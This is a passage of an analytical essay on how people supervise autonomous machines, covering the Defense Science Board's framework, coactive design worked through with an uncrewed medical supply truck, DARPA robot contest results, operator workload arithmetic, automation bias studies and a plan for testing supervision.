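Another objection is that the Board ignores a modest meaning of "fully autonomous". A machine can be fully autonomous at one task if it does the whole task without anyone's help or approval, just as a person can be fully qualified to drive a bus without being qualified to fly an airliner. Wheeler separates the autonomy of an imagined superintelligence with its own goals from the milder kind that self-driving cars and weapons can have, in which people cede significant control to the machine within its own area of work. A car that has to ask a person before it identifies an object or acts doesn't have even this milder autonomy.

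This also weakens the Board's argument from designed limits. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that someone can control an action without controlling everything that affects it. A footballer can't stop the wind, but he can allow for it and score from a free kick. People, like programs, have limited information and time, so these limits alone can't show that a machine lacks autonomy.

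The Board's comparison with soldiers fails for a similar reason. The Board wrote that no system is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is. The comparison is fair in the sense that a soldier works under orders, rules and training. But a soldier alone on patrol may still decide to shoot without asking anyone, and people worry about machines making that kind of decision.

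Bradshaw and colleagues raise a good objection to the modest meaning, which is that people tend to forget the task and remember the word "autonomous". Even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough, and a machine that does well without supervision in familiar conditions can fail badly when they change. This is a reason to name the task and conditions every time, but not to deny that the machine does the task alone.

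### A version that survives

The Board can defend its claim if it distinguishes human influence from human supervision. People influence every machine through its design and almost always through the decision to use it, but a machine can still act without supervision for a particular task, place and period. The contact mine is fully autonomous in exploding, and the drone is fully autonomous in flying home until its link returns. Both depend on people in other ways, and those people may be responsible for what happens.

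Under this version of the claim, a manufacturer that says people supervise its munition has to name someone who can watch it and change what it does during the attack. If nobody can, the manufacturer may still argue that the munition is under human control, but it has to explain how. SAE International similarly discourages the word "control" in describing cars, because engineers, lawyers and the public use the word differently, and asks anyone who uses it to specify what people decide and what the computer decides.

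Two sources make a serious case that control does not require live supervision. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can establish control by setting limits on a system's use, restricting where they deploy it and tying each deployment to a distinct human decision. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly says that people build up meaningful human control in layers over time, and rejects the idea that someone must press a button for every engagement.

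Wood's position is plausible for the drone and much less so for the mine, because a plan controls a machine only while the planner's assumptions hold. The drone's planner can check the weather and other traffic along the route that morning, and the flight home takes 40 minutes. The officers who mined the strait could not know which ships would be using it a year later, or whether their country would still be at war.

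## How to design the human and the machine together

In 2012 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to give up levels of autonomy and proposed a framework to replace them. Designers would ask who in the chain of command uses a system, how its work changes during a mission, and what might get worse when the machine does more. Two years later, robotics researchers published a more detailed procedure called coactive design. It starts from the steps of a task and ends with a list of what the operator's screen must show and let her do.

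### The Board's three views

The first view divides the work by echelon of command. A pilot or sensor operator controls one vehicle, its sensors and its radio. A section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander has to understand the whole situation and decide what to do when it changes. Designers list the mental work at each echelon and decide whether a person, a computer or both will do each part. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), a set of slides by the study's two leaders, adds that moving a function from a person to a computer affects cost and staffing as well as performance.

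The Board used this view to find work that the armed forces had neglected to automate. Most of their automation helped to steer individual vehicles, while commanders often assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand. Soldiers' small drones often needed two people, one to fly and one to watch the raw video. The Board thought existing software could let one person run several of these drones part-time. The operator would name a type of object and an area to search, and the software would plan the flight and alert the operator to likely finds.

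The second view is the mission timeline. Before a flight, software can plan the route and prepare for problems, and a commander can decide what the drone may do without asking. During the flight, software can check whether parts of the plan are out of date. At the end, it can land the drone and sort the data. The Board found that most of the effort had gone into the steady middle of the mission, when the drone follows its planned route. With a timeline, designers also have to plan the handoffs between people and software. An operator who takes over after three quiet hours, for instance, needs a summary of what has changed.

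The third view covers five trade-offs. According to the Board, autonomy can expand what a system does, but designers can lose that benefit if they ignore any of the five.

| What designers have to balance | Possible benefit of more autonomy | Possible harm | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top performance in expected conditions against coping with surprises | More precise results in situations that engineers understand | Breakdowns in unusual situations | The system needs more staff or training than its developers promised |
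| Efficient planning against thorough planning | Less computing | The system sticks to a plan that no longer fits | People improvise new plans and miss important limits |
| Central decisions against distributed ones | Each decision can go to a suitable echelon | Coordination takes a lot of work | Commanders micromanage vehicles |
| A close view against a wide one | People can choose how much detail to see over how large an area | Too much data and slower decisions | People struggle to find the important changes |
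| Short-term goals against long-term ones | People can leave routine work to the machine and concentrate on the mission | Cooperation between groups breaks down | Units pass risk or blame to one another |

Drone patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan had run into several of these problems. The original plans assumed 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and a single patrol could need 170 people. The Predator drone collected so much more data that the military needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. People still handled the Predator's take-offs and landings, and the Board thought that automating these could reduce 30% of the aircraft's operating costs.

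The framework works best as a checklist for a design review. An officer can refuse to approve a drone until its developers explain who will coordinate ten of them, or what the operator will see when the plan fails. The framework is less useful to the engineer designing the operator's screen. The Board called it a "candidate" and said that balancing performance against resilience would require a formal measure of brittleness, which the Board did not supply. Some of the framework's warning signs, such as avoidable deaths from friendly fire, appear too late to help the first people who use a system.

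### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) analyses a much smaller unit, the single step of a task. For each step, it identifies the required capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do that step alone. A robot that fetches a drink needs the refrigerator's location, the ability to open the door and recognise the can, and enough battery to return. If it lacks any of these, it depends on help.

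Interdependence can be hard or soft. It is hard when one party cannot do its part without another, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move a heavier box. It is soft when a party could manage alone but would do better with help. For example, a robot that usually recognises a coffee mug will make fewer mistakes if a person can correct it. This help can be as simple as a remark, such as "It has started to rain." The researchers have the impression that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence.

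Help also creates new needs. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to get around, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to repeat parts of the procedure as they add features. Its main steps are:

1. Split the task into steps and list the capacities each one requires.
2. List the alternatives for who performs each step and who supports them.
3. Rate how well each party could perform the step, and how much each could help another party.
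4. Find where one party needs another, or could do better with its help.
5. Choose which of these relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build features that meet these requirements, then check how they affect the other steps.

Johnson and colleagues record the ratings in four colours. For a performer, green means able to do the step, yellow means less than perfectly reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For a supporter, green means that help would save effort or time, yellow means that it would improve reliability, orange means that it is required, and red means that the supporter is unable to help.

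The fifth step turns the ratings into requirements for observability, predictability and directability. Observability means each party can see the information it needs about the other and the task. Predictability means each can rely on what the other will do next. Directability means each can influence what the other does, through orders, suggestions or warnings. The designer aims to provide enough of all three but not too much, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

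Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot described in T. W. Fong's 2001 thesis. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell which ones it could drive through. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. For the exchange to work, the person had to be able to see the obstacle, the answer had to change what the robot did, and the robot had to ask before going ahead. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

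### A supply truck meets a fallen tree

Suppose an uncrewed army truck carrying refrigerated medicine to a field hospital comes to a fallen tree. An operator at the depot supervises this truck and five others. She receives video from its front camera two seconds late, hears reports about closed roads, and can telephone the hospital. The ratings in this table are invented, and words replace the colours.

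| Step and required capacities | Truck as performer | Operator's help | Operator as performer | Truck's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the tree (detect it and brake) | Reliable | None | No ability | None |
| Judge whether the truck can get past (recognise the obstacle and measure the gap) | Unreliable | Improves reliability | Unreliable | Improves reliability |
| Choose another road (know distances, fuel and closures) | Not enough ability | Required | Reliable | Saves time |
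| Turn round (see the edges of the road behind and steer) | Unreliable | None | No ability | None |
| Decide whether the medicine can arrive late (know its temperature and what the hospital needs) | Not enough ability | Required | Not enough ability | Required |

Only the truck can brake in time to avoid a tree. At 40 km/h it covers 22 metres in the two seconds before the operator sees the tree, and she may be looking at another truck. So the engineers have to make the brakes and obstacle sensors reliable enough to work without her.

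The truck's software and the operator could each judge whether there is room to pass, but both make mistakes. The software may mistake a thin branch for a solid trunk, and the operator may misjudge the width of a gap in a flat picture. Suppose each would wrongly approve 10 out of 100 impassable obstacles. If the truck goes ahead only when both approve, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will wrongly approve one in 100. If the same muddy pictures fool them both, they could still wrongly approve 10. The operator may also accept the software's answer if she sees it first. An arrangement rated "improves reliability" may therefore fail to do so, depending on how the screen presents the problem.

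This arrangement also makes the truck take more detours than it needs to. If each party would wrongly reject 10 out of 100 passable obstacles, and their mistakes are again unrelated, the two together will reject 19.

The designer would do best to have the operator choose the next road, because she knows which bridges have closed. The truck's software can calculate distances and fuel for her. The truck and the operator each have half of the information about the medicine. The truck has a thermometer in its cargo hold but no information about the patients. The operator can't feel how warm the boxes are, but she can ask the hospital how long it can wait.

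The row for turning round shows a fault in the design. The truck sometimes fails to detect a ditch behind it, and the operator can't help because the truck has no rear camera. Adding one would change her rating from "none" to "improves reliability". Johnson and colleagues' ratings also depended on equipment. Their operator could see objects around a distant robot only after they built a screen that showed the robot's video.

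But a rear camera would not let the operator steer safely. If the truck reversed at one metre a second, the ditch would be at least two metres closer than it looked on her screen. She needs to see the planned path before the truck moves, and the truck needs to move in short stages.

With that camera added, the designer can list what the two parties need from each other.

| Step | Observe | Predict | Direct |
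|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The operator sees that the truck has stopped, and where | She knows what kinds of obstacle will make it stop | No direction needed |
| Get past | She sees a recent picture with measurements, and the software can tell whether she has opened it | The truck will not try to pass without her answer | She can say yes or no, or ask for another view |
| Choose a road | She sees several routes, and the software receives her reports of closures | The truck will follow her chosen route or stop and report a problem | She can choose, change or reject a route |
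| Turn round | She sees the edges of the road behind the truck | She sees each planned movement before it begins | She can mark a ditch, approve a movement or cancel it |
| Allow for the delay | She sees the temperature of the medicine, and the software has the hospital's deadline | She knows how soon the medicine will become too warm | She can change the deadline or the destination |

### What goes on the screen

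There are several ways to meet most of these requirements. One reasonable design would include the following:

- The operator sees the picture of the tree and the measured gap first. The software shows its own judgement only after she has given hers.
- Every picture shows its age. If nobody opens a request within a minute, the system sends it to a second operator, and the truck stays where it is.
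- Each suggested route shows the arrival time beside the time the medicine has left, along with the date of the latest report on each bridge.
- When the operator marks a road as closed, the system also removes it from the routes of the other five trucks.
- The truck draws its next movement on the rear picture, reverses one metre after she approves it, and stops.

The third requirement could determine whether the medicine is usable. Suppose the cooling has failed, and the medicine is at 5°C and warming by 1°C an hour. It must stay below 8°C, so it has three hours left. The northern road takes two hours, but the last report on its bridge came before the storm. The southern road is open but takes four hours. If the temperature is on a different screen, the operator may choose the southern road because it is safe, and deliver medicine that the hospital has to throw away. If she sees the time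 left alongside the travel times, she can send someone to check the bridge or ask another depot to send a fresh supply.

Asking for a level 5 truck on the ten-step scale would not have produced this design, because a truck whose screen shows only "Take the northern road?" above two buttons would also be level 5.

The table can also show what people would lose at a higher level of autonomy. In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues considered a computer that finds options and then waits for a person to ask it to choose one. If the computer chose without waiting, it would have more autonomy, but the person would no longer see the other options or decide when the choosing begins. Similarly, letting the truck choose its own road might save the operator a minute, but it would also remove her chance to notice that the bridge report was out of date.

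### Evidence from the robot contests

The best-known use of coactive design was in the Robotics Challenge, a series of contests for disaster robots run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Johnson and Bradshaw's employer, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), entered a team. In the first contest, held in simulation in 2013, 26 teams remotely operated a humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a tap. To encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous, DARPA delayed communications by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data.

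IHMC accepted the penalty for sending more data and designed the robot and operator as a team. It won with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, and Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to the team's ability to recover from trouble in several ways.

Their table for the hose task shows how the ratings guided their work. Because of the delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put a lot of effort into reliable walking software. Recognising the hose was easy for a person and hard for the software, so the team left it to the operator, who dragged a virtual hose onto the picture. The software then used the virtual hose's position to plan the robot's steps. This saved the team development time, which mattered because they had only nine months to prepare.

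The team had also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The robot could not check its own grip, and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let her step through the recording one action at a time, but a mistake still meant starting again. Finally, the team let her change, repeat or skip any action. In the five contest runs of the hose task, the team played 50 such recordings, and half needed intervention. Eight failed even with her help, and the team recovered from all eight.

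These figures show that the operator used the means of control she had, and that the robot often needed her. They are weaker evidence that the tables helped. The team's table does point to the robot's inability to check its grip, but the team changed the recording only after it had failed repeatedly. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method.

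Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017), in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, report that IHMC took first or second place in all three phases, the last two with a real robot. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*, 23 teams competed in the 2015 finals and only three completed all eight tasks in the hour allowed. The Robot Report says IHMC came second by letting its operator take over when the robot got stuck or detected that it was heading for trouble. The leader of the third-placed team, from Carnegie Mellon University, described a similar approach. These accounts support sharing the work between operator and robot, but they don't show that coactive design in particular is the way to do it.

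Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, members of a rival team, collected accounts from many of the finalists for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They found that operators wanted to control their robots in many ways, from moving a single joint to choosing a whole task, and to switch between them quickly. IHMC's experience was similar. Its operator used a simple virtual arm for 99% of arm commands, but the team reported that it would have failed three of the five hose runs if the operator had been unable to move individual joints.

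Atkeson and colleagues also found that all of the top six teams, including IHMC, made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. They concluded that screens should show less and offer fewer choices, and suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. Coactive design could easily lead to more crowded screens, because each extra way of helping tends to need another control. A designer can partly resolve this conflict by keeping rarely used controls available but off the main screen. The truck's operator needs "yes", "no" and "stop" far more often than she needs to redraw a route, so those three should have large buttons.

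The contests had no control group, so they can't show how much of IHMC's success came from its design method. The simulated contest is the better evidence because every team had the same robot, but the teams still differed in their programmers, practice and walking software. By the finals, their robots differed too, and the winning one combined legs with wheels. A software bug also helped cause one of IHMC's falls on the stairs.

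In a fairer trial, perhaps 20 design teams would each build a screen for the same truck, with the same time and money. Half would use interdependence tables and half an ordinary task analysis, and operators would then deal with the same blocked roads using each design. The trial would need that many teams because designers differ in skill. It would also show whether the tables were worth the time they took to fill in, which a contest victory cannot show.

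### How large the tables get

The truck's table needed 20 ratings for five steps and two parties. If every party can perform each step or support any other performer, the number of ratings per step is the square of the number of parties. A more realistic analysis might add a mechanic, a convoy commander and a nurse at the hospital, for a total of five parties, and divide the journey into 40 steps. That makes 40 × 5² = 1,000 ratings. If the designer rates them separately for day and night, and for good and bad radio links, the total is 4,000 ratings.

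Designers can leave out combinations that make no sense, such as the nurse helping to reverse the truck. They can also save the detailed analysis for steps where a mistake would be serious. Johnson and colleagues say that the tables help designers decide where to spend their effort, but do not directly address how to limit the overhead of coordination. Someone also has to choose the important steps before the table exists, so if the designer never thought about the cargo's temperature, the table would have no row for it.

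The ratings in coactive design are also coarse, because they divide a continuous quantity into four classes. "Unreliable" could describe software that misjudges one tree in five or one in 5,000. The scales that coactive design is meant to replace have a similar problem, but it matters less here because each rating covers one ability of one system, and engineers can replace the rating with a measured failure rate when they have one.

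Different manufacturers' tables would be difficult to compare, which is a serious weakness for a regulator who has to assess 50 trucks. One company might treat turning round as a single step and another might split it into six, and each would be rating its own product. A law that allowed no more than three "unreliable" ratings would reward companies for combining steps.

Individual requirements are easier to regulate than the table that produced them. A rule could bar a truck from entering floodwater until an operator has seen a picture less than 30 seconds old, and an inspector could test it in an afternoon. A regulator could also ask for the table in a permit application and choose a few rows to test. The Board similarly said that its five trade-offs should be an explicit part of requirements and reviews.

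### Teammates or tools

In a 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues predicted that machines would inevitably become capable enough to work less like tools and more like teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and others argue that designers should build tools instead.

One reason to agree with him is responsibility. If the medicine spoils, the army can question the operator, the programmers and the officer who gave her six trucks to watch, but it can't discipline a truck. Calling the truck a teammate may suggest that it shares the blame, which would reduce the blame on the people involved.

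The word can also give an operator the wrong expectations. A human driver who saw smoke over the hospital would report it without being told to, but the truck's software might not. An operator who thinks of the software as a colleague may take the lack of a report as good news.

But designers who think of the machine only as a tool can overlook the information it needs from the person. Two requirements came from treating the operator and the software as parties to the task. The software must be able to tell whether she has opened a request, and she must enter the hospital's deadline so that the software can warn her about it. Designers can also identify such needs without thinking of the machine as a teammate, as they do when they fit a lift with a sensor to detect people in its doorway.

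IHMC's own results fit the tool view well. Its operator relied on a virtual hose and virtual arms she could drag around the screen, and the team compared the technique for placing the hose to computer-aided design programs. The team arrived at these excellent tools by asking how the robot and operator depended on each other, so that method may be more useful than the metaphor the team used to describe its work.

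The disagreement has practical consequences when the machine's response conflicts with the person's order. In coactive design, the person and the machine can each direct the other, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that this could include negotiating over goals. Suppose the operator orders the truck through a ford, and its sensor measures water 1.5 metres deep. A designer who wants a teammate might let the software refuse and propose another crossing. A designer who wants a tool might have the software show a warning that the operator can override, or have the army set a depth at which the truck always stops. Under any of these designs, the operator has to know before the truck reaches the water whether her order will be enough to send it across.

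## How to test whether supervision works

An operator who supervises six trucks can fail by not responding to a truck in time, or by responding in time but making the wrong decision. Testers can measure both kinds of failure, and they can use simple arithmetic to work out which measurements they need.

### How many machines one person can watch

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. This is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then takes to bring it back up. The number of machines that one person can handle is the fan-out:

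fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a truck runs for 570 seconds before it needs help, and the help takes 30 seconds. The fan-out is 570/30 + 1 = 20. Each truck needs the operator for 30 seconds out of every 600, so 20 trucks fill her time exactly. This only works if she never rests and no two trucks ever need her at once.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for its operator to the interaction time. If each truck waits 30 seconds, the fan-out falls to 570/(30 + 30) + 1 = 10.5, or ten trucks in practice. This drop is best read as a penalty for delay, because a waiting truck takes up none of the operator's time. She could still attend to 20 trucks, but each would be stuck for longer. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

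In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions, using one of four versions of the planning software. A drone that needed help waited an average of 35 seconds if the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds if the operator had not noticed the problem. Including these delays cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by between 36% and 67%. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

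Only three people used each version, too few to tell which was best. But the gap between 35 and 264 seconds is so large that making problems easier to notice would probably help more than making them faster to solve.

The times in the formula are also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress. The estimates were consistently too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead and gave the robots shorter tasks than the robots could manage. They also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the operator has more robots to check and must remember what each one was doing. A company that times one operator with one truck will therefore tend to overestimate how many trucks she can supervise.

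### When several machines need help at once

The formula uses averages, so it treats requests for help as if they came at even intervals. A standard queueing model lets them come at random. The table keeps the averages of 570 and 30 seconds and has one operator help the trucks in the order they ask. (The model assumes that both times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short ones and a few very long ones.)

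| Trucks | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 7 seconds | 4% |
| 10 | 48% | 21 seconds | 12% |
| 20 | 87% | 93 seconds | 54% |

Twenty trucks looked manageable under the first formula, but more than half of their requests now wait over a minute. Cummings and Mitchell also cite research in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

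Even assuming that requests for help arrive at random is too optimistic, because a single event can affect every truck. Suppose a storm stops ten trucks at the same moment, and each needs 30 seconds of help from a single operator. The operator helps the first truck at once, but the tenth waits 270 seconds. If a stopped truck is safe for only a minute, the operator reaches three of the ten in time. Reaching all ten in time would take four operators, even though a single operator was busy less than half the time before the storm.

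Companies can keep more operators on duty or build trucks that can wait safely for longer. Robotaxi companies face the same choice. Either way, some spare capacity is useful. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators in an experiment and a simulation, and the simulation suggested that operators may be more effective when working below maximum capacity.

### When a supervisor makes things worse

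Now suppose that the operator reaches every decision in time. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. The error rate of the two together is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, and its supervisor catches 70% of its errors but overrides 1% of its correct decisions, the joint error rate is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0158. The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. She reduces the total by only about a fifth, because correct decisions are so common that even a 1% rate of wrongful overrides adds many new mistakes.

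The supervisor makes things worse if she adds more errors than she removes, which happens when (1 − *e*)*f* is greater than *ec*. The break-even value of *f* is therefore *ec*/(1 − *e*), or about 1.4% in this example, and it falls as the machine improves. The next table compares this machine with one that makes a tenth as many errors, with the same supervisor for both.

| In 10,000 decisions | Machine with 2% errors | Machine with 0.2% errors |
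|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone | 200 | 20 |
| Machine errors the supervisor misses | 60 | 6 |
| Correct decisions she wrongly overrides | 98 | 100 |
| Total errors with the supervisor | 158 | 106 |

With the better machine, the supervisor multiplies the errors by five. To help, she would have to override fewer than about 0.14% of its correct decisions. In practice she might learn to trust it and override it less, but then she might also catch fewer errors.

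These totals treat all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Suppose each missed error does harm *M* and each wrongful override does harm *K*. The supervisor then reduces the total harm as long as *f* is below *ecM*/((1 − *e*)*K*). If software picks out targets for an attack, a missed error could kill the people in a civilian car, while a wrongful override lets a tank escape. If the missed error is ten times as bad, the break-even value of *f* rises from 1.4% to 14%, so a cautious supervisor is well worth having. On a ship under missile attack, a wrongful override could sink the ship, and the tolerable value of *f* could be much lower. A test should therefore report *c* and *f* separately, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed errors from wrongful overrides.

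The queue also limits how many errors the supervisor can prevent. With the first machine, she prevents 42 more errors than she adds in every 10,000 decisions. If only half of the decisions reach her before the machine acts, that figure falls to 21.

### What experiments show about catching errors

Automation bias lowers *c*. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, raises *f*.

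Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people rely too much or too little on AI in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

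The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not in itself a mistake. The participants also had good reason to want help, because in five practice rounds with no time limit they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. A supervisor who can't do the task has little basis for rejecting the machine's answer, however sceptical she is.

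Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice in switching to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for background and practice scores.

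This is encouraging for armies, but the experiment can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Their practice scores were also much better, although these did not predict automation bias in the adjusted comparison.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the test described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when it described the adviser as still in training. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than to the adviser's actual reliability. In real use, their judgement would depend on the accuracy of the manufacturer's claims.

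These results should not go straight into the joint-error formula. A participant whose first answer matched the AI's wrong answer had nothing to switch, so the switching rate does not show how many AI errors got through. Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, which would be a very poor value of *f*. That figure probably includes rounds in which the participant and the AI already agreed. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 rounds, so if the AI was right in about half of the rounds, they would otherwise have had to reject nearly all of its correct advice.

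Automation bias also includes errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The aircraft test did not measure these, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Omissions may be a growing problem with AI. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model given one task can leave out an unexpected hazard it would otherwise report, and that a person who trusts the model would find it hard to notice the omission.

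Much of the other evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did a task that fitted their job, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that matched experts to tasks in this way. Online workers paid per judgement have little reason to check the AI's work. So a company that tests supervision on students or online workers may underestimate how well its operators would supervise, although experts can still become careless after months with a reliable machine.

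Small amounts of effort can affect whether people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. If accepting a route takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the form will probably lower *c*. The effect of time pressure is less clear. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, it may depend on the task.

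### Are two better than one?

The joint-error formula compares a supervised machine with the same machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses a stricter comparison, between a person and AI working together and whichever of them did better alone. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

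The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments shows the pattern clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in both of these tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
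| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

With the reviews, people changed four more answers per hundred from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, their changes produced a net gain of 17 right answers per hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Woods expected something similar in 1985, when he imagined a computer consultant whose user could only accept or reject its answers.

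Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, so some of the data may be wrong. But the studies hardly overlap with those in the 2024 analysis, and the two analyses agree closely.

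Both analyses undermine the assumption that adding a person must make a system more accurate, but neither is a reason to remove the supervisor from a weapon or a truck. In nearly all of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, usually in a laboratory, and few involved anything like a three-hour patrol. Average accuracy also gives no extra weight to rare fatal errors.

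They also suggest how a supervisor might help. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this finding was exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments. The truck's operator is useful because she knows which bridges have closed and can telephone the hospital. If she only looked at the same pictures as the software, she might add more errors than she removed.

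### A test plan

The first requirement is to test the machine alone, the operator alone where possible, and the two together on the same cases. Without results for the machine alone, nobody can tell whether the supervisor helps.

The second is to break the catch rate into steps. To stop an error, the operator has to notice it, judge it correctly, act in time and give a command that works. If she notices 90% of errors, judges 90% of those correctly, acts in time on 90% of the ones she judges correctly, and gives a command that works in 95% of the remaining cases, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 69%. Nearly a third of the errors get through, even though she succeeds at each step at least 90% of the time. By measuring the steps separately, the designer can also see whether to improve the alarm, the display, the staffing or the radio.

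#### Make the failures rare

Operators behave differently when they expect a machine to fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. But most experiments make failures common. In the aircraft test, half of the kinds of advice were wrong. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the software missed one conflict in five. These tests may therefore make supervisors look more alert than they would be with a reliable machine.

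Testing supervision at realistic failure rates takes a long time. If operators catch about 70% of machine errors, testers need about 81 errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. If the machine gets 2% of decisions wrong, the test requires about 4,000 decisions, or 34 hours at 30 seconds each. If it gets 0.2% wrong, the test takes 340 hours. Planting many more errors in one session would save time but would also make the operator more watchful than usual.

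It is better to test many operators for a full shift each and plant only one or two errors per operator. This keeps one unusually good or bad operator from skewing the result. The planted errors should include wrong actions, missing alarms, and mistakes that look plausible on the screen. Testers should treat perfect scores with caution, because a group that catches all of 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of 14%.

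Testers need a large sample to measure wrongful overrides for a different reason. If *f* is about 1% and the break-even value is 1.4%, they have to estimate *f* precisely to tell the two apart. Estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 correct decisions, and more if each operator's decisions tend to resemble one another.

#### Use a realistic workload

Testers should use the operators who will do the job, with the number of machines, length of shift and other duties they will have in service. The test needs quiet periods as well as busy ones. Cummings and Mitchell compressed missions of several hours into 30 minutes. This is a sensible way to study queues, but it can't show whether an operator still notices a silent fault in the third uneventful hour.

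The test should also include at least one event that affects many machines at once, such as a storm, a jammed satellite signal or a bad software update. If the company plans for one operator to supervise ten trucks, it should find out what happens when all ten stop at the same time.

#### Compare the time available with the time needed

The time available runs from the start of the failure to the last moment when someone can prevent the harm. It should not start with the alarm, because there may not be one. The time needed includes any wait in the queue and the time to notice the problem, understand it, decide, send a command and let the machine respond.

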